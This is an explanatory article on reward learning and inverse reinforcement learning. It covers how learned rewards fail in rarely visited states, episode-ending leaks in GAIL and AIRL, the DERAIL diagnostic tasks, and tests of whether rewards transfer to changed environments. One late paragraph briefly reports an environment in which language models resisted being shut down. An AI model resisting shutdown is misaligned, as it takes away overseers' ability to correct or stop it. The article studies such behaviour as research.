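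Testers can also check a learned reward as they would any other prediction, by measuring its average error on data held back from training. This average can be small even when the reward is badly wrong in a state that rarely appears in the data. Suppose a cell D, to the left of A, has a true reward of −5 and a learned reward of 2, and the learned reward is correct everywhere else. If one step in 10,000 in the data enters D, the average error is only 0.0007. But an agent trained on this reward will go to D and stay there, because the learned reward for D is twice that for C. Starting from A, it collects a total true reward of −50, when it could have collected 9.

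Training caused this by changing which states the agent visits. The error was in a cell that accounted for 0.01% of the data, but the trained policy spends all its time there. Optimisation makes this outcome more likely than chance alone would, because it searches for the highest learned reward, which may be an overestimate in a rarely visited state.

To show this effect in their maze, Gleave and colleagues built a reward that matches the true one except near one spot behind the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.00005 on transitions from an expert and 0.017 on random movements, and the second figure was half the distance of a learned reward that trained good policies. Yet policies trained on the built reward scored −30, compared with −5 for policies trained on the true one. The distance was large, at 0.40, only on a mixture of expert and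 random behaviour, in which the agent often got round the wall and then strayed.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed level of error, some realistic data distributions still permit high regret.

Both can be true because the limit on regret depends on how rare the rarest cell is in the data. Suppose every cell makes up at least a share p of the data and the average error is ε. Then the error in any one cell is at most ε/p, and regret is at most 2ε/(p(1 − γ)). In the example with D, p is 0.0001, so guaranteeing a regret below 1 would take an average error below 0.000005, which is 1/140 of the error that looked excellent. If D made up 10% of the data, an average error below 0.005 would be enough.

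The gap therefore closes if the error is very small relative to how often the rarest state that matters appears in the data, or if the data covers the states a trained policy will visit. Christiano and colleagues' method helps with coverage because it collects comparisons of the policy's latest behaviour. Fluri and colleagues found that similar problems persist even with another common precaution, penalising the policy for moving far from a reference policy.

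### When the environment gives the answer away

A learned reward can also pass a test because the environment reveals the goal. In MountainCar, a standard task, a weak car has to rock back and forth to reach a hilltop, and the episode ends when it gets there. A reward of −1 for every step, wherever the car is, therefore makes it best to reach the top as soon as possible. In CartPole, where the episode ends when a balanced pole falls, a reward of +1 everywhere is enough, as in the running tasks. According to the documentation of imitation, an open-source library of reward-learning and imitation algorithms, a learner can solve either task by getting only the sign of the reward right.

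Some algorithms have a built-in bias towards long or short episodes. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) explain in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that GAIL and AIRL implicitly give zero reward after an episode ends. One common formula for turning the classifier's output into a reward is always positive, which favours long episodes, while another is always negative and favours short ones. With the right sign for the task, GAIL can reach a third of expert performance without seeing any demonstrations, according to the imitation library's account of a later version of that paper.

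Amanda Dsouza (2022), in *Reward Leakage in Imitation Learning*, removed the demonstrations from GAIL's training objective, which left a penalty that was the same for every observation. In several mazes seen through camera images, this agent learned quickly, while a version of GAIL that used the demonstrations failed. The experiment was small, with three runs per task, but included a useful control. In a maze where an episode could end at the goal or in lava, the agent without demonstrations learned nothing, because the end of an episode no longer meant that the agent had reached the goal.

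Kostrikov and colleagues propose also learning a reward for the state after an episode ends, so that the algorithm is not committed to rewards of one sign. But according to the imitation documentation, this only lets all algorithms exploit the leak equally well. The documentation recommends fixed-length episodes, and by default the library does not allow AIRL, GAIL or its preference-comparison algorithm to be trained on episodes of varying length.

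The *seals User Guide* (Gleave, Freire and colleagues, 2020) describes the seals suite, which contains diagnostic tasks and "renovated" versions of standard benchmarks. In the running tasks, the episode continues after the robot falls. A reward of 1 everywhere then gives every policy the same return, so the robot can no longer learn from it to stay upright. The learner also always observes the robot's position, because the guide requires observations to contain everything needed to calculate the true reward.

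For other tasks, seals provides wrappers, which are small programs that sit between the environment and the learner. One replaces the end of an episode with a state in which nothing further happens, whatever the agent does. Another starts the next episode without signaling that the last one has ended.

Atari games also leak information through the image. If the score is on the screen, a learner can find a reward that tracks the digits without learning what earns points. A seals wrapper can hide the score by covering chosen rectangles of the image with a plain colour. HumanCompatibleAI's *Releases* records that the developers added score masking for seven games. Most of the suite's Atari environments still show the score, according to seals' *Suite of Environments for Algorithms that Learn Specifications*, so good results on those games call for more caution than results on the running tasks.

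### The published scores for AIRL

The imitation project has published AIRL scores on five renovated running and swimming tasks. *imitation* (Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2022) reports average returns over five runs, and the project's undated *Benchmark Summary* gives newer figures over ten runs. The newer figures probably date from 31 October 2023, because the project's *Release Notes* (2023) announce benchmark results with version 1.0.0, released that day. In the table, 0 is the return of a random policy and 1 is the expert's. The 2022 column applies this scale to the published averages.

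| Task | AIRL, 2022 | AIRL, newer figures | Behavioural cloning, newer figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.09 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Half Cheetah | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Hopper | 1.02 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Swimmer | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Walker | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.96 |

AIRL's score rose from nearly random to nearly expert on Ant and fell by more than a third on Half Cheetah after the developers tuned the settings and moved to new versions of the tasks. The algorithm was nominally the same. The newer runs on Half Cheetah also vary widely, with a standard deviation of 0.41. A single AIRL score therefore reflects the settings and the random seed as well as the method.

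These figures are the true returns of the policy that AIRL trains alongside its reward, measured in the environment that produced the demonstrations. They show that the implementation can imitate an expert without help from episode endings. The benchmark doesn't train a new policy on the learned reward, change the environment or measure the reward's distance from the true one, so it can't show whether the reward is right. In the maze, AIRL learned policies with near-expert scores alongside rewards that could not train a new policy.

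Behavioural cloning and GAIL, which infer no usable reward, do better on this benchmark, averaging 0.93 and 0.94 against 0.79 for AIRL. Fu and colleagues, who introduced AIRL in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had found almost no difference between it and GAIL on their own imitation benchmarks. They let the reward depend on actions as well as states in those runs because they were not concerned with transfer.

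## What goes wrong in tasks that isolate one difficulty at a time?

When a learner does badly at making a simulated robot run, the cause may be a faulty reward, a badly tuned training algorithm or the way episodes end. Freire and colleagues designed the tasks in DERAIL so that a low score would point to one cause. They compare the tasks to unit tests, which are short checks that each test one function of a program.

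The diagnostic tasks follow three principles. Isolation means that each task tests for one ability, such as coping with noise, or one common fault. Parsimony means keeping each task as simple as possible, so that many algorithms can run on it and repeating every run is practical. Coverage means making the whole suite varied enough that an algorithm that passes every task will probably do well on ordinary problems too. The experiments didn't check whether this is true, because they used only the diagnostic tasks.

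The researchers tested two maximum-entropy methods (the 2008 version that scores whole paths and the 2010 causal version), behavioural cloning, GAIL, AIRL, and Christiano and colleagues' preference comparison method. All the implementations were public, including three of GAIL and two of AIRL. Each algorithm ran with 15 random seeds for 500,000 steps. Methods that learn from demonstrations also received 500,000 steps from an optimal demonstrator, which is 100,000 episodes in a five-step task. A shortage of demonstrations therefore can't explain the failures, but poor settings might, because the researchers left most settings at their defaults.

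Each algorithm's score is the true return of the policy it produced, scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the expert gets 1. Freire and colleagues presented the results at a workshop of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The software ranking is now only of historical interest, but several of the failures follow from the methods themselves and can be worked out by hand.

### A shortcut that works half the time

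RiskyPath has four states: a start, a halfway point, a goal and a trap. The agent can walk safely to the halfway point and then to the goal. It can also try a shortcut that leads straight to the goal half the time and into the trap the other half. The reward per step is 1 in the goal, −100 in the trap and 0 elsewhere. Each episode lasts five steps, and an agent that reaches the goal or the trap stays there until the end.

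If we count the reward of each state on arrival, the safe route returns 4, because the agent spends one step at the halfway point and four at the goal. The shortcut returns 5 if the agent is lucky and −500 if it is not. Its average return is therefore −247.5, so an agent that maximises expected return never takes it.

The 2008 method gives each path a weight of exp(return). When chance plays a part, the obvious extension is to multiply this weight by the probability of the chance events along the path. The safe route then has a weight of exp(4), about 55. The lucky shortcut has a weight of half exp(5), about 74, and the unlucky one has a weight of practically 0. If these were the only paths, the model would predict that the agent takes the shortcut and gets lucky 58% of the time, and almost never takes it and gets unlucky. No real agent could do this without controlling the coin toss.

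*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the mistake as a trade-off. Under the path formula, an agent can in effect choose the outcome it wants by accepting a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of that outcome's probability, which here is log 2, or 0.69. The lucky shortcut returns 1 more than the safe route, so it still scores higher after the penalty. The −500 does not affect this comparison because it belongs to a different path, which the model lets the agent avoid.

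Fitting the model to demonstrations does not correct the mistake. The demonstrator always takes the safe route, so fitting favors rewards that make this route likely. Raising the goal's reward relative to the halfway point helps the lucky shortcut most, because it reaches the goal one step sooner, while lowering that reward makes routes that linger at the halfway point more likely. The best fit makes the goal worth about 0.85 more than the halfway point and the trap so bad that its path has zero probability. The model then assigns a probability of 35% to the safe route, 40% to the lucky shortcut and 25% to lingering.

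These routes average one step at the halfway point and four at the goal, as the demonstrator's do, so the feature counts match even though the predicted behaviour is wrong. An agent that took the shortcut in 40% of episodes would end up in the trap in 20% of them, losing an average of 100 in reward per episode.

Maximum causal entropy averages over the possible outcomes of an action before taking the exponential. Under the true reward, the expected value is −247.5 for the shortcut and about 4 for the safe first step, so the predicted probability of the shortcut is almost zero. The path formula takes the exponential of each outcome first, which lets one good outcome outweigh a terrible one. If nothing depends on chance, the order makes no difference, and *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that each path then has the same probability under both models.

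Consistent with this analysis, the path version scored poorly on RiskyPath and the causal version scored well. Freire and colleagues explain that the other algorithms avoided the problem because they use individual states and actions instead of whole paths.

### Two tasks that differ only in a sign

In EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm−, the agent can move back and forth between two states for up to ten steps. From one of them it can also move to an end state, which stops the episode. Each step gives a reward of 1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−. The agent therefore gets a total of 10 or −10 if it continues for all ten steps, and 2 or −2 if it leaves as soon as it can, after two steps.

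A built-in preference for long episodes helps in EarlyTerm+ and hurts in EarlyTerm−, so running both tasks reveals it. Two of the GAIL implementations matched the expert in EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random in EarlyTerm−. The third succeeded in EarlyTerm− but did worse than random in EarlyTerm+. Anyone who had tried only one of the tasks would have mistaken the effect of the reward formula's sign for successful learning.

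Scores below random can be very low. In EarlyTerm−, a random agent lasts 3.9 steps on average, so an agent that never leaves scores −3.3. Freire and colleagues cut such scores off at −1 to keep the tasks comparable.

They adapted the tasks from a three-state example in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, which shows that rewards with the wrong sign can also lead an agent off the route to a goal. The demonstrator goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Under GAIL's always-positive reward formula, the step to state 2 earns about 0.30 and the step to the goal about 0.48. Turning back earns almost nothing, because the demonstrator never does it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the demonstrator's route earns a total of 0.77. But an agent that turns back once and repeats the first step before going on to the goal earns 1.06, so it prefers the loop.

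AIRL's formula can produce both positive and negative rewards, but most are negative early in training because the classifier can easily distinguish a clumsy learner from an expert. Kostrikov and colleagues observed that agents then often learn to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

Their remedy, learning a reward for the state after an episode ends, works best when all endings mean the same thing. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) points out that only some of a task's endings may count as success. The remedy represents every ending by the same state, so the learner can't give a good ending a higher reward than a bad one. In that paper's experiments, a version of the remedy also needed more experience than ordinary GAIL.

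Preference comparison had trouble with both EarlyTerm tasks for another reason. The implementation compares stretches of equal length, which all have the same return in these tasks. The comparisons therefore contain no information about the reward's sign, and the learned reward keeps its random starting values. Some runs matched the expert by luck, while others did no better than random.

### A part of the tree that nobody demonstrated

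InitShift is a tree with two levels of forks, and the agent takes action 0 or action 1 at each fork. From the root, action 0 leads to the left-hand fork and action 1 to the right-hand one. At the left-hand fork, action 0 gives a reward of 1 and action 1 gives −1. At the right-hand fork, action 0 gives −1 and action 1 gives 2. The demonstrator starts at the root and takes action 1 twice to get the reward of 2.

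The learner then has to start at the left-hand fork, which no demonstration reaches and where the best choice is action 0. Since the demonstrator takes action 1 at every step, methods that let the reward depend on the action tend to give action 1 a high reward everywhere. At the left-hand fork, action 1 earns −1, while random choices earn 0 on average, so these methods scored below random. Methods whose reward depends only on the state scored closer to random. Their preference between the two unvisited leaves depends on the reward function's arbitrary initial values.

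The scores below random are partly due to the designer's arbitrary choice of which action to reward. If the designer had swapped the two rewards at the left-hand fork, the demonstrations would have been the same, and learners that favour action 1 would have scored 1. No method can do better than guessing from these demonstrations unless it also uses other information or assumptions that favour one of the two arrangements.

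Preference comparison was the only method that succeeded on InitShift. It compares behaviour that the learner produces from its own starting point, so the comparisons show directly that one leaf is better than the other. InitShift is a mild form of the transfer problem because it changes only where the learner starts, not the dynamics. Seals' *Diagnostic Tasks* lists separate training and test versions of InitShift in the public release.

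### The other six tasks

| Task | What the agent has to do | What makes it difficult | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoisyObs | Reach the centre of a 5 × 5 grid and stay there | The observation contains two coordinates and 20 random numbers | Behavioural cloning was nearly optimal; one GAIL implementation did much worse than the other two |
| Branching | Make ten correct choices in a row, with two options each time | Any mistake leads to a dead end without reward | Methods with demonstrations tended to do well; preference comparison often did not |
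| Parabola | Adjust its height to follow a curve that changes every episode | Actions can take any numerical value | Most methods did well, but behavioural cloning was close to random |
| LargestSum | Say which half of a list of 50 numbers has the larger sum | The observation is large | Behavioural cloning matched the expert; most others did not |
| ProcGoal | Walk to a goal ten steps away on a very large grid | Most starting positions are new to the learner | Behavioural cloning matched the expert; most others scored lower and varied between runs |
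| Sort | Put four random numbers in order by swapping them | The policy has to compare numbers it has not seen before | Behavioural cloning earned nothing; most others did reasonably well |

Behavioural cloning was nearly perfect on some of these tasks and nearly useless on others. Freire and colleagues suggest that methods which infer a reward generalise better to new states because they favour goal-directed behaviour. ProcGoal fits this explanation poorly, because behavioural cloning solved it even though most of its starting positions are also new. Freire and colleagues suggest that its whole-number positions and small set of moves made generalisation easier. LargestSum is an ordinary classification problem with one-step episodes, so copying errors cannot compound over later steps. The experiments did not test these explanations separately.

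On Sort, even a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that received the true reward failed to match the expert in some runs, so a learner's low score on this task doesn't show that its reward was wrong. A high score doesn't show that the reward was right either, because the experiments measured what the policy earned and didn't compare the inferred reward with the true one.

One version of AIRL let the reward depend on the action, and another restricted it to the state. The first version did better on most tasks. A state-only reward makes success impossible on LargestSum, because the whole task is to choose the right action. Freire and colleagues suggest that on other tasks, rewarding the correct action makes planning easier because the agent does not have to work out where the action leads. Rewarding actions brings the method closer to copying the demonstrations, and in InitShift it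 led the learner to repeat action 1 in the wrong place.

### Why preference comparison avoids what it has not asked about

Only one of the 1,024 possible sequences of choices in Branching leads to a reward. A method with demonstrations can copy that sequence, while preference comparison has to find it by accident several times before the comparisons change the reward estimate much. The 500,000 steps make 50,000 episodes, so an agent that kept choosing at random would find the reward about 49 times. In practice the agent stops choosing at random, because its policy trains on the current reward estimate while it searches.

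Suppose the agent often visits a state worth 0.5, and the learned reward function estimates that value correctly. By chance, the agent reaches a new state worth 1. The reward function has not been trained on this state, so its estimate is arbitrary, say 0.1. Training then makes the agent avoid the new state and return to the familiar one. Because the comparisons use the agent's own behaviour, few of them will include the new state, and the estimate may stay at 0.1.

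If the first estimate had been 2, the agent would have returned to the state, and further comparisons would have lowered the estimate. So drawing comparisons from the policy's latest behaviour corrects reward estimates that are too high but can fail to correct those that are too low.

An experiment with NoisyObs gave this account some indirect support. Freire and colleagues enlarged the grid to 7 × 7 and varied the number of random values in the observation from 5 to 500, with 24 seeds and 3 million steps per run. More noise lowered the best scores but made the runs more alike. The average score was higher with 50 random values than with 5 or 500. They think some noise helps by preventing the policy from settling on one kind of behaviour too soon, although it also makes the true reward harder to learn.

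They then tried three changes to the algorithm:

- They slowed down the training of the policy, so that its behaviour would stay varied for longer. This improved the score on Branching only modestly.
- They made the agent take a random action 10% of the time while it was producing behaviour for comparison. This gave the most stable results. Scores were similar to the original's or substantially higher on every task, with clear gains on Branching and LargestSum.
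- They gave the agent a bonus for states and actions that rarely appeared in the comparisons. This also helped on Branching and LargestSum but did badly on Parabola and ProcGoal, probably because those tasks have so many states that the agent kept exploring.

The case study supports the diagnosis, since every change that made behaviour more varied helped on the task where exploration is hardest. The success of the 10% rule is harder to carry over to work with people. A program made the comparisons here, whereas a person would have to take the time to judge stretches that contain pointless moves.

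### Bugs, wrong assumptions and missing data

On Parabola, one implementation of AIRL came close to the expert while the other scored below random, though both had the same kind of demonstrations and the same amount of training. This points to a fault in the second implementation's code or settings. Such scores can become outdated quickly. By 2022, Gleave and colleagues had released the imitation library with automated tests covering 98% of its code, and they had checked its algorithms against earlier published results.

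These problems come from wrong assumptions, which neither correct code nor more demonstrations would fix. A correct implementation of the path formula will still favour the gamble in RiskyPath, and a reward that ignores actions can't describe LargestSum. Termination bias can occur even when each implementation calculates its formula correctly, though it looks like a bug because it varies between implementations. It comes from assuming that the state after an episode is worth zero while using a formula that allows rewards of only one sign.

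Algorithms fail on InitShift because the demonstrations leave out the only choice that matters, and neither better code nor a better model of the demonstrator can supply the missing data. In Branching, preference comparison also lacks the data it needs, but this gap comes from how the algorithm collects behaviour, and a small change to that process helps to fill it.

Supplying many demonstrations keeps these causes apart, but it also means that the suite provides little evidence about learning from a few. When demonstrations are scarce, a deliberately simplified assumption about the demonstrator's planning can help. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied how many steps ahead the learner assumes the demonstrator is planning. They found that this number controls how complex a policy the learner can fit, so choosing it well can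 prevent overfitting. They recommend learning it together with the reward instead of fixing it in advance.

*how to design environments for understanding model motives* recommends studying language models in situations where several explanations of their behaviour are plausible at first, which is nearly the opposite of isolating one difficulty. Its example is an environment by Palisade Research in which models resisted being shut down. Self-preservation, unclear instructions and a learned habit of finishing tasks could all have been the cause, and further investigation pointed to the instructions. Such an environment gives investigators practice in finding an unknown cause, while a DERAIL task checks for a cause its designers already had in mind.

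Human demonstrators introduce causes of failure that the DERAIL tasks leave out. The experiments involved no human participants, so an algorithm can pass every task and still infer the wrong reward from a person who makes mistakes. Suppose a person in RiskyPath badly underestimates the danger of the shortcut and takes it in half of all episodes. A maximum causal entropy learner, given that the goal is worth 1 per step, models the person as understanding the odds. It can then fit the person's choices only by giving the trap a positive reward, roughly half that of the goal.

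## Does a learned reward still work when the environment changes?

InitShift changed only where the learner started. A stricter transfer test changes what the actions do. A reward that describes the goal should still train a good policy after this change, but one that describes the demonstrator's habits should do little better than copying the old behaviour.

### How AIRL separates the goal from the route

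Fu and colleagues designed AIRL with this test in mind. If π is the learner's current policy, its classifier estimates the probability that a move came from the demonstrator as

exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)).

The algorithm alternates between adjusting the score f to make the classifier more accurate and training the policy to achieve a high f while keeping its choices varied. Once the learner matches the demonstrator, the classifier outputs one half for every move, so exp(f) equals π(a|s) and f equals log π, the habit reward.

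For an entropy-regularised demonstrator, log π is also the action's advantage, which is the value of taking the action minus the value of the state. Suppose cell C in the corridor gives a reward of 1 for every step that begins there. Without the entropy bonus, A, B and C then have values of 8.1, 9 and 10. Moving right from B has an advantage of 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, and staying there has an advantage of 0.9 × 9 − 9 = −0.9. No action has an advantage above 0, so after the roadblock an agent trained on these scores can keep trying to move right forever.

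AIRL therefore splits f into g + γh(s′) − h(s). If g can depend on the action, it can equal the whole advantage while h stays at zero, and the classifier works just as well. If g can depend only on the state, it has the same value at B whether the agent moves right or stays. The difference between those actions then has to come from h(s′), which depends on where the move leads. In the corridor, setting g to 0, 0 and 1 and h to 8.1, 9 and 10 reproduces every advantage exactly, so g is the true reward and h contains the values. The designer discards h and trains a new policy on g, and this policy learns values that suit the new environment.

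### A moved wall and two disabled legs

Fu and colleagues first tried both versions in small random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where one state gave a reward of 1. The state-only version recovered the true reward, while the version that could use actions recovered an advantage function. They then drew new transition probabilities and trained new policies on the learned rewards. The state-only reward produced optimal behaviour, while the other produced behaviour only slightly better than random choices.

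In a larger test, the agent was a point that had to reach a goal in a maze. In the demonstrations it passed a wall on the left, but that route was then blocked and it had to pass on the right. Only the state-only version of AIRL reached the goal consistently. With rewards that depended on actions, the agent still took the left route.

The last test used the ant, a simulated four-legged robot that had learned to run forward. The researchers shrank and disabled its two front legs. An agent trained on AIRL's state-only reward turned to face forward and crawled on its hind legs, although the original robot had run sideways. It scored 130.3, compared with 315.5 for an agent trained on the true reward. An imitation policy trained with GAIL scored −58.8, and an older adversarial method that classifies whole paths scored about −44 whether or not its reward was state-only.

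The comparison with GAIL favours AIRL, because GAIL's policy got no further training in the changed environment. The version of AIRL with action-dependent rewards is a fairer comparison because it did get that training. Its agent still failed to move forward, which supports the explanation that restricting the reward to states made the difference. The older method failed even with this restriction, but it had also learned poorly in the original tasks.

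A score of 130.3 is only 41% of what the same training algorithm achieved with the true reward. The maze result may also be fragile, because policies trained on AIRL's finished rewards performed poorly in Gleave and colleagues' maze, even though no wall had moved.

Restricting AIRL to state-only rewards lowered its score even when the environment did not change. On Half Cheetah, it scored 892 with state-only rewards and 1,840 with action-dependent ones, while the expert scored 1,811.

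### What the argument assumes

Fu and colleagues proved that if a state-only reward fits the demonstrator's policy, it equals the true reward up to a constant and therefore works under any dynamics. The proof holds only when the true reward depends on the state alone. If the demonstrator also cares about effort, for example, a state-only reward may be unable to represent that preference.

The demonstrator must also be entropy-regularised. If it always takes the best action, its behaviour can fit more than one state-only reward, as with rewards 1 and 2.

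The proof's last assumption is that the dynamics connect all the states through chains of links, where two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. A state-only reward can contain the shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) only if the term is the same for every action in s, so all the states that can follow s must have the same potential. If links connect all the states, the potential is the same everywhere, and the shaping only adds a constant.

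Suppose the agent in the corridor has to move at every step. A and C are linked because B leads to both, but nothing links them to B, so B can have a potential of −2 while the others have 0. This changes the rewards of A, B and C from 0, 0 and 1 to −1.8, 2 and −0.8. The agent behaves as before because it has to pass through B every second step. If a designer later lets the agent stay put, it will settle in B, where the true reward is 0. If staying put had been possible during the demonstrations, the altered rewards would have led to different behaviour from the demonstrator's, and the learner could have ruled them out.

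### Changing colours, positions and numbers

A household robot faces more than moved walls. It also meets objects in new places, colours and numbers. Toyer, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation*, built a suite of tasks to measure the effects of such changes separately. A robot with a gripper moves around a flat workspace that contains coloured blocks and coloured goal regions. It has eight tasks:

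- push a block into the opposite corner
- drive into a goal region
- push every block of the region's colour into the region
- arrange the blocks in a line
- find a duplicate of a given block
- remove the one block whose colour differs from its region's
- sort the blocks by colour
- sort the blocks by shape

The researchers demonstrated each task with a keyboard, always from the same starting arrangement. Each training run used ten demonstrations, and the learner received only camera images. The researchers then tested the trained policy on the original arrangement and a set of variants, scoring its performance from 0 to 1. Episodes had a fixed length, so their endings could not reveal the goal.

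Some variants don't exist for every task, so the two numbers in each pair in the table cover the same tasks. The first number is the average score on the original arrangement. The averages for dynamics, number and all changes together are calculated from the published scores for each task.

| What changes | Behavioural cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Positions, by up to 5% | 0.64 → 0.56 | 0.72 → 0.69 |
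| Friction and motor strength, slightly | 0.64 → 0.61 | 0.72 → 0.70 |
| Shapes of blocks | 0.61 → 0.52 | 0.68 → 0.60 |
| Colours | 0.64 → 0.39 | 0.72 → 0.27 |
| Whole layout | 0.59 → 0.14 | 0.69 → 0.22 |
| Number of blocks, with new shapes, colours and positions | 0.55 → 0.08 | 0.63 → 0.09 |
| Everything that applies to the task | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.19 |

Both methods coped with slightly different physics but failed almost completely when objects were moved far from their original positions. The variant that changes the number of blocks is a poor test of counting because it also moves the blocks, and that change alone made most policies fail. Toyer and colleagues also tried a variation on GAIL, which did worse than the original on most tasks, and a form of apprenticeship learning, which scored almost nothing except on the task of driving into a region.

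None of these experiments included AIRL or trained a new policy on a learned reward in the changed workspace. They are good evidence that copied behaviour transfers poorly, but they don't show that an inferred reward would have done better.

### Missing information or poor generalisation?

Toyer and colleagues left out some variants because the demonstrations would not have shown which behaviour was correct. In the corner task's demonstrations, the block always starts at the bottom right and ends at the top left. The demonstrator may want it in the top-left corner or in whichever corner is opposite its starting point. If the block started at the bottom left, the first goal would require moving it to the top left and the second to the top right, and no method could work out which was right from the demonstrations alone.

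Sorting by shape is a clear case of the other kind of failure. When only the colours change, the blocks keep their shapes and positions, so the demonstrator's original movements would still earn full marks. Yet behavioural cloning's score fell from 0.35 to 0.06 and GAIL's from 0.44 to 0.02. A learner that ignored colour would have avoided this drop.

In the region task, GAIL's scores depended heavily on the camera view. With a view centred on the robot, GAIL scored 1.00 in the original arrangement and 0.40 when the region had a new colour. With a fixed overhead view, it scored 0.95 on the new colours. The demonstrations contained the same information in both cases, so they must have contained enough to make success possible. But the overhead view lowered the score for new layouts from 0.71 to 0.08.

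The colour-matching task falls between these cases. Every demonstration starts from the same arrangement, so the region is always the same colour. If it is blue, the demonstrations fit both "collect the blocks that match the region" and "collect the blue blocks". A person would probably guess the first, but only because of experience with such tasks. A learner that collected blue blocks for a red region would be wrong, but its inference from the demonstrations would have been reasonable.

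The policies mostly failed in less reasonable ways. Some froze or drove in the wrong direction when a block had a new colour. In the task with one mismatched block, the robot drove in a similar forward arc wherever it started. This looks like a failure to generalise, since the behaviour doesn't serve any plausible alternative goal.

Training on slightly shifted and rotated images raised behavioural cloning's score for small movements from 0.41 to 0.56. Altering the colours in the training images helped little with new colours. Training one network on all eight tasks lowered the score for new colours from 0.39 to 0.30, possibly because the network used colour to recognise which task it was doing.

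### How large a change in dynamics can a reward survive?

When only the dynamics change, we can say more precisely which rewards will transfer. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) analyse demonstrators who value varied behaviour and visit each state at least occasionally. Their results therefore don't cover MAGICAL's new layouts, which put the learner in states that no demonstration reached.

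One of their examples has two states, with a true reward of 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. Whatever the agent does, the next state is state 0 with 75% probability. Since actions make no difference, the demonstrator chooses them at random, and it would do the same if state 1 had a reward of −1. The reversed reward therefore fits the demonstrations perfectly. Suppose a new environment gives the agent full control, so that action 0 always leads to state 0 and action 1 to state 1. An agent that maximizes the reversed reward will then go to state 0 and stay there, where the true reward is 0.

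This example also shows a gap in the argument for state-only rewards. Both rewards depend only on the state, and each state can lead to either state, so the linking condition holds. But the claim that all possible successors of s must have the same potential is true only when each action has one possible outcome. When outcomes are random, only the average potential of the next state has to be the same for every action.

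Principal angles measure how far the unidentifiable reward changes in one environment differ from those in another. A reward for two states and two actions is a list of four numbers. If we set constants aside, the rewards that behaviour can't distinguish from the true one form a line through it. In the first environment, these rewards differ from the true one by the same amount for both actions in state 1. In the environment with full control, a potential of 1 in state 1 adds 0.9 for moving there, subtracts 0.1 for staying there and subtracts 1 for leaving. Multiples of these changes give a second line, at an angle of 42° to the first.

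We can draw the two lines on a sheet of paper, crossing at the true reward. Demonstrations in the first environment show that the reward is somewhere on the first line, but not where. In the second environment, only the distance from the second line affects behaviour. The lines cross at 42°, so a reward a distance d from the truth along the first line is d × sin 42°, or 0.67d, from the second. Even a large error would do little harm if the lines almost coincided, but the full error would affect behaviour if they were at right angles.

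With more states, each line becomes a space with more dimensions, and there are several angles between the two spaces. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that the loss in the new environment, counting the bonus for variety, is at most

(2/η) × max(2ε/σ, D² sin² θ),

where θ is the largest of these angles and D is the greatest distance between any two rewards that the learner considers possible. The number ε measures how far from optimal the demonstrator looks under the learned reward, so it is small when the fit is good. The constants η and σ depend on the environment and on the type of bonus. If the fit is very good, halving a small angle reduces the guaranteed loss to about a quarter. Considering fewer rewards also helps, by making D smaller.

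They also proved that sin θ is at most γ/(1 − γ) × √(n/k) × the size of the change in the transition table, with n states and k actions. This guarantees a small angle when the probabilities change slightly, but it doesn't help with a roadblock. Blocking the move from B to C changes only one transition, yet the limit is about 12.7, which is uninformative because a sine can't exceed 1. With the usual entropy bonus, σ can also become exponentially small as the agent looks further ahead, so the guarantee may require an almost perfect fit. These are worst-case conditions, and a reward may transfer well without meeting them.

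Even when demonstrations identify the reward in principle, a learner may need a very large number of them. In the first two-state environment, suppose one action in state 0 raises the chance of staying there from 75% to 76%. This makes a state-only reward identifiable, but a demonstrator with β = 1 takes that action 49.8% of the time under the true reward and 50.2% of the time under the reversed one. A learner would need about 130,000 observed choices in state 0 to tell the two rewards apart with 95% reliability. Demonstrations in other environments can be more informative, and Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study how to choose them in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

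### How estimation errors reach the new environment

A designer with only one source environment can also remove the ambiguity by assumption, as economists do when they fix the reward of a reference action. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) start from such an assumption and study what happens to the remaining statistical errors in a target environment where the dynamics, the discount factor and the strength of the preference for variety may all differ.

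The assumption matters more after the dynamics change than before. Suppose an analyst of the corridor assumes that staying put is worth 0 in every cell, although each step in C is really worth 1. The only reward that fits both the behaviour and this assumption gives C a potential of 10. Moving right from B then has a reward of 9, and moving left from C has a reward of -9. This reward produces the same behaviour as before in the open corridor. After the roadblock, however, the agent receives 9 every time it tries to move right from B, so it never takes the detour. Hao and colleagues treat the normalised reward as the correct one, so their guarantees don't cover this kind of mistake.

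The obvious procedure is to estimate the reward in the source environment, then use it to plan in the target. Under the Bellman equation, the value of an action should equal its reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Fitted values usually miss by a small amount, called the residual. In this two-stage procedure, any residual from the source becomes an error in the reward, and the agent plans with that error as if it were part of the goal.

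Hao and colleagues propose solving the equations for both environments together. Near the correct solution, this joint procedure in effect calculates how much the source residual has distorted the reward and cancels the distortion. Halving the residual roughly halves its effect on the target values in the two-stage procedure, whereas the joint procedure has no such direct effect. Errors in the estimated dynamics of either environment remain, and only more data or better estimates can reduce them.

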